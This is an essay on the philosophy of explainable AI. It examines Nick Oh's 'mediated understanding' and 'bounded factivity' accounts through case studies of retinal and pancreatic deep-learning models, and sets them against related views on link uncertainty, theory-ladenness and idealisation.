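# Mediated understanding as an account of how explanations carry knowledge from AI systems to people

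## What has to pass between a trained model and a person

In the philosophy of science, mediated understanding is an account of how people can learn about the world from a machine learning model whose workings they cannot follow. Nick Oh (2024) named the account in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* and argued that an explanation can carry knowledge from a model to a person even if it leaves much out, as long as its users state its limits and test what it suggests. The account is part of a wider debate about explainable AI, the field that builds tools for understanding such models. Most of the models in dispute are deep neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. A training procedure adjusts the units' settings until the program's outputs match known examples.

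In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google Research trained networks of this sort on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. They used images from 284,335 patients to predict each patient's age, blood pressure, smoking and sex, among other things. For sex, the networks scored 0.97 on a measure called AUC, which means that given a random pair of photographs, one of a man and one of a woman, they ranked the two correctly about 97 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. The score was the same in two separate groups of patients.

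Eye doctors had not known that a photograph of the retina could reveal a person's sex. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) point out that retina specialists cannot readily tell sex from these photographs. They trained their own network, which identified sex correctly in 86.5% of usable photographs and 77% of those that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade.

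A doctor who sees these results will want to know what the networks are picking up. To find out, Poplin and colleagues used heat maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that seem to matter most to the output. For sex, the maps mostly marked the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. From this the doctor learns where to look, but not whether to look at the disc's shape, its colour or the vessels that cross it. The maps also came from smaller, weaker networks trained on the same data, not from the large ones that scored 0.97. Nine years later Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still call the features responsible for the prediction elusive.

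### Thousands of numbers and a few causes

Yamashita and colleagues came at the same task from the human end. They took 42 measurements of each photograph, every one of which has a name: how oval the optic disc is, the angles of four major blood vessels, the angle from the disc to the fovea (the spot of sharpest vision), and colour readings at nine places. A regression gives each measurement x a weight β and turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1:

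score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₄₂x₄₂))

Anyone can read the score's weights. In the paper's samples, women had more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener tint around the disc. The score correctly identifies the sex of 80.4% of people over 40. The paper compares this with 97% for neural networks, but that figure is Poplin and colleagues' AUC, which does not measure the percentage of correct answers. Korot and colleagues' network, with an AUC of 0.93, was right 86.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because the groups of patients differ, but the named measurements may do nearly as well as a network of that quality.

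A photograph enters a network as a long string of pixel values, not as a list of named measurements, and each layer computes a new string of numbers from the one before. *Beyond Human* (Fazi, 2020) describes each of these strings as a new representation (the form in which a system holds information), which then serves as input to deeper layers. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. A thousand numbers fix a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, where distance and direction still have exact meanings even though nobody can picture it. Training adjusts the network's parameters until photographs of women tend to land in one region of such a space and photographs of men in another. The direction that separates the two regions may mix thousands of pixel values, and it need not match "oval disc" or any other phrase that a doctor would use.

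A causal account, by contrast, describes what would change if someone altered one factor and left the rest alone. Yamashita and colleagues found that their measurements predict sex better in older children than in younger ones, and they tentatively suggest that sex hormones may affect how the retina looks. If that is right, a change in hormone levels during puberty would change the retina. A doctor can reason with such a claim, apply it to patients unlike those in the data, and think of ways to test it. The network's representation records which patterns in photographs go with which sex, and those associations could have many causes.

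The weight on disc shape, one of the 42 measurements, shows how the score would change if that measurement were different. It does not explain what makes a disc oval. A model with few parts and clear names is easier to read than a network, but that does not make it a causal account.

### Why opening the model is not enough

Looking inside the network may not show the doctor how it works. In 2016 the information scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity, which Fazi takes up. A company may keep its algorithm secret. The person looking may lack the technical training to read it. Or the technique itself may be hard to understand, because optimisation in many dimensions does not match what Burrell calls "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation".

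Secrecy and lack of training have ordinary remedies. Korot and colleagues faced mild forms of both. They were clinicians who built their network without writing code, on a Google platform that chose the network's design automatically and gave them little insight into the choice. Google could remedy the secrecy by publishing the design, and the clinicians could take a course.

Full disclosure would not remove the mismatch. Suppose the doctor receives all 22 million parameters of the kind of network that Poplin and colleagues used, together with the training photographs and a year of an engineer's time. With enough patience, she could redo the whole calculation for one photograph by hand, but she would get the same output and no shorter answer to her question. For each of nearly 1.8 million photographs, the training procedure compares the network's output with the known answer and shifts the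 parameters slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. Because reducing error is the only criterion, nothing in training favors parameters that stand for something a person could name. Examining the units one at a time would not help either. Fazi notes that a network spreads what it has learned over many variables and that their effects are non-linear, so what one unit contributes can depend on what the others are doing.

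Other kinds of model can present the same problem as neural networks. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the philosopher Andrés Páez quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's remark that a large enough linear model, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. If Yamashita and colleagues had used 42,000 named measurements, the doctor would be little better off. This kind of opacity depends on how a model's size and structure compare with what a person can keep in mind. Oh is also concerned with this kind, since he restricts his account to models that are open to inspection.

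### The phenomenon, the model and the explanation

Oh uses three letters to keep apart things that are easy to run together. The letter f stands for the phenomenon: the true relation between inputs and outcomes in the world, here between a photograph of a retina and the sex of the person it belongs to. The model, h*, is the function that training selects, out of all those that a network of the given design could compute, as an approximation to f. The explanation, p*, is what some method then derives from h* as an approximation that people can read. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write g* for p*. They set the three in a chain,

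f ← h* ← p*

in which each arrow runs from the thing that does the approximating to the thing it approximates. How well h* matches f is the model's reliability, and the AUC of 0.97 is a measure of that. How well p* matches h* is the explanation's faithfulness. Poplin and colleagues' heat maps have a high score for reliability standing behind them, but the score does nothing to show that the maps are faithful.

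The doctor may be asking either of two questions. She may want to know how h* produces its outputs, which Oh calls model understanding and takes to be the usual interest of computer scientists. Or she may want to know how and why the eyes of men and women differ. This is phenomenon understanding, which scientists in other fields mostly want from a model. She could have either without the other. Someone might establish that a network depends on the optic disc and still not know how men's and women's discs differ, and Yamashita and colleagues learned something about discs without examining a deep network. In practice, people slide from one kind of understanding to the other. Poplin and colleagues, for example, treat heat maps of their networks as signs of "pathological phenomena that can be studied further" in eyes. This is a modest step, since they propose only further study. Much of the dispute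 over Oh's account concerns what would justify a stronger conclusion about the phenomenon.

Methods for producing p* differ in the information they provide. Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to one output. For images, the result is usually a heat map, and the review *A panoramic perspective* describes these maps as the most widely used explanations for retinal photographs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes two well-known attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, as fitting a simple model that predicts how the complex one behaves near a given input.

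A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that gets a different output from the model. In the retina example, it would be an edited copy of a patient's photograph, as close to the original as possible, that the network assigns to the other sex. By comparing the two pictures, the doctor can learn one change that would have been enough to flip the answer, though there may be many others.

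Concept-based methods begin with an idea people already have. A researcher collects photographs with markedly oval discs and others without, looks for a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two sets, and measures how much the output changes as those numbers move in that direction. The result is a statement such as "this output is sensitive to disc shape".

Circuit-level explanations describe which units in a network respond to what, which later units they feed, and how the output changes when a researcher switches some of them off. Researchers sometimes distinguish this work from post-hoc explanation, which produces simplified accounts of a model after training. Oh and Jin count circuit-level explanation as another way to get from h* to p*, because even a very detailed account of the network is still an account of it.

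### Knowing that and understanding why

A doctor could ignore the puzzle of predicting sex from a photograph, which Korot and colleagues themselves say has no clinical use, but a similar puzzle about cancer is harder to ignore. In 2026 Mayo Clinic published results for REDMOD, a system that looks for early signs of pancreatic cancer in CT scans. It measures hundreds of features of tissue texture and structure, according to the Aerospace Medical Association's *Mayo Clinic AI Detects Pancreatic Cancer Earlier*. The researchers ran it on nearly 2,000 scans that had all been read as normal, including some from patients later diagnosed with the disease. It flagged 73% of those cancers, at a median of about 16 months before diagnosis. The National (2026) reported that this was nearly double the rate of specialists who reviewed the same scans without it.

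Suppose the system flags a scan in which the radiologist sees nothing wrong. If its record is good enough, she may come to know that this patient's risk is raised. How much it is raised depends on how often the system also flags healthy people, which the 73% figure doesn't measure. She does not yet understand why the risk is raised or what is happening in the tissue. A person can gain knowledge of a result through testimony, by accepting what a reliable source reports. Understanding seems to require more, and Oh and Jin use a definition from the philosophers Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz, on which understanding a subject typically means knowing things about it and also grasping how they connect.

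Páez distinguishes several kinds of understanding. Understanding-why concerns a single outcome, such as why the system flagged a particular scan. Objectual understanding concerns a whole subject or system, such as pancreatic cancer or REDMOD. Functional understanding means grasping what a thing is supposed to do without grasping how it does it, which is how most people understand a brake pedal. Páez thinks this falls well short of what explainable AI aims to provide.

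He also lists ways in which philosophers have distinguished understanding from knowledge, and notes that all of them are controversial. Some hold that luck can rule out knowledge without ruling out understanding. Some hold that people can always tell whether they understand. The difference most relevant to p* concerns truth. Nobody can know something false, but many philosophers think a person can understand something partly through falsehoods, as when a physics student learns about motion from a plane without friction. The simplifications in p* need not disqualify it if these philosophers are right, but they might if understanding is factive, meaning that it requires truth.

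### Human concepts and machine concepts

An explanation may have to do more than shorten what a model has learned, because the model may use concepts that people lack. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, illustrated this difficulty in 2022 with a diagram of two overlapping circles, which Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reproduce in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. One circle, H, holds the concepts that people have, and the other, M, holds the concepts that a machine has. "Concept" here loosely covers ways of grouping things, ways of evaluating them, and skills. The overlap, H∩M, contains the concepts that both share. H−M contains the concepts that people have and the machine lacks. For the retina networks, puberty is presumably one of these, since they were trained on photographs and a few facts about each patient. M−H contains the concepts that the machine uses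 and people do not have.

Hewitt and colleagues' example of M−H comes from the board game Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a 37th move that looked very strange compared with how top professionals usually play, and it won the game. Hewitt and colleagues suppose that the move was based on some general pattern on the board that human players had not thought of and still do not understand.

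Hewitt and colleagues are also wary where human and machine concepts seem to overlap. Researchers found a single unit in a language network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and OpenAI called it the "sentiment neuron". A familiar label like this makes it easy to stop looking for differences between the machine's grouping and the human one. Hewitt and colleagues would rather write sentiment with a small M attached, as a reminder that the two probably differ in ways nobody has yet charted.

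The picture also shows what each kind of explanation can reach. A concept-based method that starts from ideas people already have can find only what is in the overlap between M and H. A heat map or an edited photograph can display the effects of something in M−H, but the viewer has to form the concept. A circuit-level account may isolate a part of the network that has a consistent function but that no one has a word for.

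Disc shape and vessel angles would be in the overlap between human and machine concepts, if networks use them to identify a patient's sex from retinal images. Korot and colleagues suspect that people cannot grasp much of what else the networks use, because no human can match a network at combining billions of tiny variations between pixels. If human and machine concepts are incommensurable, with no common standard for comparing them, no explanation will convey the remaining features to people. However, Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) describes work in which ophthalmologists and non-experts became better at detecting the difference. People can evidently learn to see some sex difference in the retina, although it may not be what the networks use.

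## The mediated understanding account and its main example

Suppose the doctor with the retinal photographs has a network that identifies sex well and a heat map that marks the optic disc, but she doesn't know what about the disc matters. On Oh's account, she is in a good position to start learning about eyes. Oh holds that scientific understanding from machine learning comes from combining the model's behaviour, the methods that interpret it, knowledge of the field, and empirical tests. None of these four has to supply the understanding by itself, so a crude heat map is good enough if someone who knows eyes can turn it into a claim about discs and someone then checks the claim.

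### From the model to the phenomenon and back

One direction of work goes from the model to the phenomenon. A researcher uses an interpretation method to find a pattern in the network's behaviour, forms a hypothesis about the world from it, and tests the hypothesis. In the retina case, the pattern is that the network's output depends on the disc. The doctor knows that discs vary in size, colour and shape, so she guesses that women's are more oval than men's and measures discs in photographs from new patients. These measurements don't depend on the network, so any difference she finds holds even if the heat map is faulty, and testing a wrong guess takes her only a few days.

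The account is strongest here because the explanation only has to lead people to hypotheses worth testing, and does not have to count as evidence for anything. Oh usually wants explanations to do more than this. In the first version of his paper, he calls interpretation methods "active participants in knowledge creation", and in both versions he says that their place in the cycle justifies relying on them. But the cycle includes the test. Without it, the heat map gives the doctor only a hunch about eyes, and Oh does not claim otherwise.

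In the other direction, from the phenomenon to the model, a researcher's knowledge of the field guides which methods she picks and how she refines them. For example, an eye doctor can see that a heat map will never separate the disc's colour from its shape, so she may use an edited photograph or a concept-based method instead. Test results also help her decide what to examine next. If men's and women's discs have the same shape, either the map was misleading or the network relies on some other property of the disc.

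All of this assumes that h* is a good approximation of f, as Oh explicitly states. If h* approximated f poorly, a perfectly faithful explanation would describe the behavior of a bad model.

### Truth within stated limits

If understanding is factive, p* faces a problem, because an explanation as accurate as the network would be as hard to follow as the network itself, and a simpler one must get something wrong. Oh responds with bounded factivity, which he defines as "truth within explicitly acknowledged limits and simplifications". He asks the user of an explanation to know where it departs from the model, state the conditions under which it holds, relate it to existing theory, and draw predictions from it that could fail.

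In the retina example, the standard would rule out the claim that "the network tells the sexes apart by the optic disc". It would allow a claim such as "in photographs of this kind, a smaller network trained on the same data depends mostly on the region around the disc, and the map doesn't show which property of the region matters". From the second claim, a reader can tell what she may infer and what she would still have to find out.

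The name echoes bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited time and information do well to settle for a good enough choice. Oh draws the parallel himself. Simon gave up the ideal of a perfect chooser without concluding that human judgment is worthless, and Oh wants to give up the ideal of a perfect explanation in the same way.

### Evidence that links a model to the world

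In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a person can learn from a model without seeing how it works. She begins with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, whose workings are fully visible. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent two groups of residents. Whenever more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square. He repeated this until no coin had to move. The board ended up segregated, even though a coin could stay where it was with only 30% of its neighbours matching.

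Anyone can follow Schelling's model of segregation from start to finish. But when he published it, it could not explain why any real city is segregated, because nobody had evidence that mild preferences about neighbours lead people to move house. It gave a how-possibly explanation, which shows how segregation could arise from such preferences alone. A how-actually explanation required evidence that these preferences do drive people's moves, and tests in the early 1990s gave limited support. Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the thing it models.

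She then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. The first classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous. Dermatologists already knew a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so the link is strong, and doctors can use the network to understand why a given mole deserves a biopsy. The link is weaker for the second network, Deep Patient, which learned from the records of more than 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, apparently because doctors screen for it at routine check-ups, and Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The third predicted from dating-site photographs whether a person was gay or straight. Its developers presented it as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it relied on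 grooming and on how people pose for profile pictures, and Sullivan finds the link almost entirely missing. She concludes that opacity can't be the main obstacle to understanding, because three equally opaque models differ so much in what people can understand with them.

The last network also shows that link uncertainty is different from inaccuracy. Given five photographs of each person, it achieved an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Oh describes link uncertainty as the gap between a model's predictions and empirical reality, which would make it a kind of prediction error. A model that predicts very well can still have link uncertainty in Sullivan's sense, if nobody knows what its success implies about causes. Oh needs Sullivan's sense, since he already assumes that the model predicts well.

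Sullivan thinks people could understand very little with a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. Deep networks avoid this problem because their builders know how they trained them and can use heat maps to catch the worst cases, such as a network that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. So her argument already relies on after-the-fact explanations to check whether a model is fit for use. Oh also uses them to propose hypotheses.

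Sullivan raises a worry about models that also applies to explanations. Once the evidence is in, it may provide all the understanding, so that the model is no longer needed. She replies that Schelling's model still helps to explain segregation after the tests, and that even a temporary tool would not need to be transparent. Oh can say much the same about explanations. A heat map that leads someone to a true and surprising fact about discs has been useful, even if nobody looks at it again.

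Sullivan has since developed the comparison with Schelling in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, which treats machine learning models in science as highly idealised toy models. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen 2026) challenges that comparison and treats machine learning models as what philosophers call phenomenological models, which capture a pattern without representing what produces it. The dispute matters for Oh because a toy model at least offers a possible cause. If a trained network offers only a pattern, the person interpreting it has to supply a possible cause.

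### Reading the model as a whole

Sullivan leaves open what a researcher should extract from a network once the link is in place. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a precise answer for one class of questions. They call traditional scientific models "elementwise representational" because every element stands for something. In Newton's account of two attracting bodies, for example, one symbol stands for a mass and another for a distance. A network's weights don't work this way, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect little from attempts to assign them meanings one by one. They show a single unit in an image network that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees.

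Their alternative is to let the model represent the phenomenon only as a whole and to question it from outside. The running example concerns a fictional researcher, Laura, who has real data on pupils in Portuguese schools and wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills. A simple linear model gives her

mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − average Portuguese grade)

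on a scale from 0 to 20, and the 0.77 has a plain meaning. A network that uses everything in the data cuts the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights has a meaning she could report.

So Laura asks something of the network as a whole. Write Y for the mathematics grade, P for the Portuguese grade and X for everything known about a pupil. She wants the average of Y among pupils with a given P. The best possible predictor m, under squared error, gives the average of Y for any full description X, and probability theory then supplies the step she needs:

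E[Y | P] = E[m(X) | P]

If Laura could average the outputs of the ideal predictor, m, for all the pupils with a certain Portuguese grade, she would get the answer to her question about pupils. She has only a network that approximates m, so she averages the network's outputs and gets an approximate answer. Freiesleben and colleagues call this kind of calculation a property descriptor. It must give the right answer when applied to the ideal predictor, and it must be continuous, so that a network close to the ideal gives an answer close to the truth.

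The last step is to estimate the error in the answer. Error can come from the difference between the network and the ideal predictor, and from the limited number of pupils in the average. Laura's error bands are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, where she has few pupils. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network. The bands are also valid only if the training procedure would find the ideal predictor on average, which nobody can test.

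In the literature Oh draws on, this is the clearest case of an explanation that provides information about f and indicates how much to trust it. The method finds only associations, though. Laura learns that pupils who do well in Portuguese tend to do well in mathematics, but not what would happen if a school taught more Portuguese. Freiesleben and colleagues also concede that a question this simple doesn't require machine learning.

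They also distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about the world, a difference many users of explanations overlook. An auditor checking whether a model is fair or faulty may probe it with any inputs, including combinations that never occur. A scientist who wants to learn about pupils should average only over pupils who could exist. The same plot can therefore be useful for one purpose and misleading for the other. Auditing has to come first, because a scientist needs grounds for trusting a model before she learns from it.

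### Theory in the data and the methods

Some philosophers think no amount of care will help, because a machine learning model contains no theory. They say it starts from data, without any conception of the phenomenon, so it can predict but not explain. In *The Devil in the Data*, the preprint that Oh cites, Mel Andrews (2023) replies that machine learning in science is necessarily theory-laden. "Theory" here includes any knowledge or conception of the subject.

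The argument begins with induction. Inference from observed cases to new ones, whether by a person or a program, requires an assumption about how the cases are related, and data alone can't supply it. *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025), a later version of the paper, says that scientists bring in theory when they formulate the problem, collect and select the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. Those who try to keep theory out end up with unexamined assumptions and mistake statistical artefacts or arbitrary modelling choices for discoveries.

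In Oh's view, this removes a reason to treat networks as a special case. It also explains why he lists knowledge of the field as a separate element. The same point applies to explanations, since anyone who chooses a heat map over an edited photograph has already assumed something about what kind of answer would be informative. The first version of Oh's paper goes further and claims that explanation methods remain useful even where a model's builders gave little thought to theory, because the methods can help expose what the builders took for granted when they chose the data.

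### How the account changed

Oh's position began with *Position*, an abstract for a 2024 workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The abstract defended incomplete explanations of high-stakes decisions and gave equal weight to interpretable models and to explanations produced after the fact. The first full version turned to science, called the position Computational Interpretabilism, and relied heavily on a comparison with human experts, who often can't say how they reach their judgments. The revision drops the name, keeps mediated understanding and bounded factivity, and covers the comparison with experts in one paragraph near the end.

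The two versions also differ in one clause. The first says that direct access to a model's mechanics is "not necessary" for scientific insight, while the revision says that it is "neither necessary nor sufficient". The original wording responds to critics who say that nobody can learn from a model without seeing how it works, and the addition rejects the expectation that a full account of the network would settle questions about the world. Schelling's checkerboard supports the addition, since everyone had complete access to its mechanics and still lacked an explanation of real segregation.

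In the revision, Oh also changed what he asks of the explanations. He first assumed that they capture the model with "imperfect but non-trivial fidelity" and excluded methods that do no better than chance. He now assumes that they suit the task, that someone has validated them, and that they belong to a structured scientific practice. The account therefore depends less on the match between p* and h* and more on what scientists actually do next. The revision includes a real study, whereas the first version only sketched an imagined medical system.

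### A hundred pancreases

Klein, Ziegler and colleagues published the study, *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*, in *Nature Communications* (2026). Oh worked from a 2024 preprint. Type 2 diabetes leaves only subtle traces in the pancreas, and pathologists can't reliably tell from a tissue sample whether its donor had the disease. The team wanted to know whether a network could do so, and what it would detect.

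The team took tissue from 100 living patients who were having pancreatic surgery in Tübingen or Dresden, 35 with type 2 diabetes and 65 without. They used six stains. Three mark hormone-producing cells in the islets, the small clusters scattered through the pancreas. These stains target insulin in β-cells, glucagon in α-cells and somatostatin in δ-cells. The other three mark blood vessel linings, fat cells and nerve fibres. For each patient, the team made six ordinary microscope slides with one stain each and two fluorescence images with three stains each. One fluorescence image combined α-cells, δ-cells and nerve fibres, and the other combined β-cells, vessels and fat cells.

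A whole slide is too large for a network to process at once, so the team cut each slide into squares about 115 micrometres wide. One network turned every square into a list of numbers. A second network gave each square an attention weight, combined the weighted lists, and predicted whether the donor had diabetes. The team developed the networks on 75 patients and kept 25 for the final evaluation.

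On those 25 people, the ordinary slides gave an average AUC of 0.833, with the nerve stain highest at 0.895. The fluorescence set with α-cells, δ-cells and nerve fibres reached 0.956. That is very good for a task pathologists cannot do, but it is the highest score from six combinations of stain set and image format, all tested on the same 25 people.

To explain the predictions, Klein and colleagues used the attention weights as a coarse heat map, then applied several attribution methods to find the pixels that mattered within the most heavily weighted squares. Islets, fat cells, connective tissue and nerve fibres appeared repeatedly. In the ordinary slides, connective tissue got more weight in patients with diabetes. With the fat stain, fat cells got more weight in patients without diabetes on the ordinary slides, but in patients with diabetes on the fluorescence images. Klein and colleagues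 warn against comparing the two techniques directly. They also say that the maps show which regions are important but not why.

The explanation's role ends here, and the rest of the work was ordinary measurement. The team trained another program to outline islets, fat cells and connective tissue on the slides. From the outlines they computed biomarkers, here meaning measurable tissue features that might be associated with the disease. These included islet area, the area and number of fat-cell clusters, connective tissue area, and the average distance from an islet to the nearest fat cell.

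### What the regressions tested

Klein and colleagues then tested whether the biomarkers are associated with diabetes after accounting for other differences between the patients. The groups also differed in age, sex, weight and underlying disease, and a heat map can't rule out that a network learned to detect one of those instead. Their regression estimated the log-odds of diabetes from all the biomarkers together, controlling for those differences and allowing for hospital and stain. The results for the ordinary slides are below. The last column converts each coefficient into the factor by which the odds of diabetes change when the measurement rises by one standard deviation.

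| Biomarker | Coefficient | p-value | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from islet to nearest fat cell | −0.633 | 0.007 | 0.53 |
| Area of connective tissue | 0.524 | below 0.001 | 1.69 |
| Number of fat-cell clusters | −0.401 | 0.011 | 0.67 |
| Area of fat-cell clusters | 0.266 | 0.035 | 1.30 |
| Area of islets | −0.237 | 0.216 | 0.79 |
| Number of islets | 0.088 | 0.404 | 1.09 |

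These effects are sizeable, given that one standard deviation of age roughly doubles the odds. The regression could also produce unwelcome results. Patients with diabetes had smaller islets on most stains in a simple comparison, but islet area no longer had a clear association with the disease once the controls were included.

However, the regression was not an independent test, because it used the same 100 donors as the rest of the study, including the 75 whose slides had trained the networks. The team chose what to measure by looking at what had helped the networks separate these patients, then found that several of those measurements separated the same patients. If the networks had picked up a chance pattern in this sample, it could have appeared in the regression table too. Only the accuracy scores come from people the networks had not trained on, and those scores test h*, not the claims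 about fat and connective tissue.

The p-values are probably too small as well. The regression treats the data as 600 observations, six slides from each of 100 people. Klein and colleagues explain that they could not include a term for the individual patient because all six slides from one person have the same diagnosis. If the six slides carried no more information than one, the standard errors should be about 2.4 times larger (the square root of six), and none of the six biomarkers would reach the usual 0.05 threshold. The slides surely carry some separate information, so the correct standard errors lie somewhere between the reported values and these larger ones. The fluorescence images provide a partial check because they gave one set of biomarkers per person, and none of those biomarkers was significantly associated with diabetes. Klein and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number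 of measurements, which is plausible, but one would also expect it if the repeated slides had inflated the first result.

Oh draws two discoveries from the study, and neither fits his account as well as he suggests. One is that α-cells, δ-cells and nerve fibres predicted diabetes better than β-cells, which he takes as a challenge to the usual focus on β-cells. But the team learned this by comparing accuracy scores, which required no explanation method. They also offer a less exciting interpretation. The nerve stain faintly marks islet cells, including β-cells, so the best-performing set may have contained information about β-cells. On the ordinary slides, the three islet stains performed about equally well.

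The other discovery is that islets lie closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, which suggests that substances released by fat cells harm the islets. Oh says that this hypothesis came directly from the explanations, but Klein and colleagues present their finding as support for an existing hypothesis and cite a 2019 paper by Felicia Gerst, a member of their own team, and others. They had included a stain for fat cells from the start. They call their search for biomarkers "largely unbiased", but Andrews's point applies here, since a network can identify fat cells as important only if someone has decided to make them visible. The explanations seem to have turned a suspicion into something measurable, the distance between islet and fat cell. If nearby fat impairs the islets, patients whose islets lie further from fat should secrete more insulin. The team's regression for insulin secretion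 checks this more directly, and the result is discouraging. The coefficient for distance was 0.053, with a p-value of 0.184.

The study still has merit. Its finding on connective tissue agrees with earlier work on other donors, which reduces link uncertainty in the way Sullivan describes, and the team has made its data public and asked for similar work on other groups of patients. In Oh's terms, Klein and colleagues went from pattern to hypothesis and began the test. To finish it, researchers would have to specify the biomarkers in advance and measure them in new donors. They would need to intervene to learn whether fat cells do the damage, for instance by growing islets with and without fat cells beside them.

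The study also lacks the kind of guarantee that Freiesleben and colleagues offer. Laura's average estimates a defined quantity about pupils, with an error band, whereas an attention map of a pancreas doesn't estimate any defined quantity about diabetes. Everything Klein and colleagues learned about the disease from the maps therefore depends on the later measurements.

### The limits Oh admits

Oh acknowledges that he relies on a single case study and that examples from other sciences would strengthen his argument. He also restricts the account to supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers, and says that other kinds of learning may need a different treatment. This restriction excludes generative models, including the chatbots through which most people now encounter AI. He sets aside ethical questions about who is owed an explanation.

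Oh's most serious admission is that he has no measure of bounded factivity. He leaves to future work what would count as sufficient bounds in scientific practice, and how to measure faithfulness when the goal is to understand the phenomenon instead of the model. The diabetes study shows why these questions are pressing. Klein and colleagues state many limits: tissue from only part of the organ, possible effects of the disease that led to surgery, stains that can bind to the wrong thing, and maps that don't show why a region matters. They even mention that the regression has no term for the individual patient. A reader applying Oh's standard can confirm that they disclosed all this, but can't use it to decide whether the claim about fat cells is safe to believe.

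## How a simplified explanation can convey understanding

Oh's standard lets a person rely on a partly false explanation as long as she knows where it is wrong. Philosophers of science have long argued over whether anyone can understand something through such an explanation. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022) presents the problem for neural networks as a dilemma. A fully accurate account would be as hard to follow as the network, but a simpler one will usually contain idealisations. These are deliberate falsehoods that scientists build into a model to make its subject easier to grasp, and it is puzzling how a false account could help anyone understand the network.

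The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin holds that every explanation of a black-box model must be wrong, because one that was right in every respect would just duplicate the model. Designers of explanations face a similar choice between faithfulness and usability. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for software that detects fake reviews, contrasts rationales that are faithful to the model but nobody can use with friendly stories that have little to do with what the model did.

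The dilemma is not quite right, because an explanation can leave things out without saying anything false. For example, "Covering the optic disc changes this network's output for this photograph" could be true, short and easy to understand. But a doctor who wants to know about the next photograph needs a statement that covers many cases, and a short general statement about a complicated network will usually have exceptions.

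### The gas law and the weighted sum

The philosopher Will Fleisher answers critics like Rudin by comparing explanation methods to idealised scientific models. He grants that a simple explanation computes something different from the network and sometimes predicts a different output. But he argues that it can still give people understanding, as some of the best-known models in physics do despite similar inaccuracies.

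His main example is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

which relates a gas's pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T by means of a constant R. The law treats the gas as a collection of particles that do not interact, and no such gas exists. A more accurate equation, due to Johannes van der Waals, allows for the particles' size and their attraction to one another. For one mole of carbon dioxide at room temperature in 25 litres, the two equations give pressures that differ by about 0.4%. If someone squeezes the same gas into half a litre, the ideal law gives about 50 bar and van der Waals's equation about 40. In the thin gas, then, the false assumption does no harm. It is even informative, because a law that works with the interactions set to zero shows that they make almost no difference there.

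LIME, one of the attribution methods described earlier, simplifies a network in a similar way. For a single photograph, it hides different parts of the image, records how the network responds to each altered copy, and fits a weighted sum to the responses, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. Although the network is not a weighted sum, if its output near this photograph rises and falls roughly as the sum predicts, the sum correctly identifies which regions matter there and which can be ignored. Fleisher argues that explanations of this kind simplify the network, mark the factors that make no difference, and highlight one of the network's many causal patterns.

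The comparison establishes that an explanation can be false in some respects and still give people understanding, but not that any particular explanation does. Physicists know at what pressures the gas law breaks down, because they can measure gases and have a better equation to compare it with. Someone looking at LIME's output usually doesn't know how much the original photograph can change before the weighted sum stops being accurate.

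### True enough for what?

The philosopher Catherine Elgin claims, more boldly, that idealisations are part of scientific understanding and not just a convenient route to it. Elgin (2004), in *True Enough*, calls them felicitous falsehoods. They diverge from the facts, but they exemplify features that they share with the facts, and so give people access to those features. A tailor's swatch similarly shows the weave of the cloth but not the size of the suit. A later book with the same title, *True Enough* (2017), adds that scientists expect better models to replace the current ones, but do not expect the plain truth to replace models altogether. To take an example from a review of *True Enough*, astronomers calculating orbits may treat each planet as a point with mass and no size, and nobody expects them to stop doing so.

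In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), Elgin argues that modellers ought to neglect some features, because too much information hides patterns and many real regularities show up only under idealising assumptions. If that is right, a complete account of a network would be a poor explanation even for someone with the patience to read it. Elgin doesn't think every such falsehood is acceptable, since theories containing them have testable consequences and can turn out to be wrong. Whether a falsehood is true enough depends on its purpose. A heat map that shows only the optic disc could be true enough for a doctor deciding what to measure, but badly misleading for an engineer who has to repair the network.

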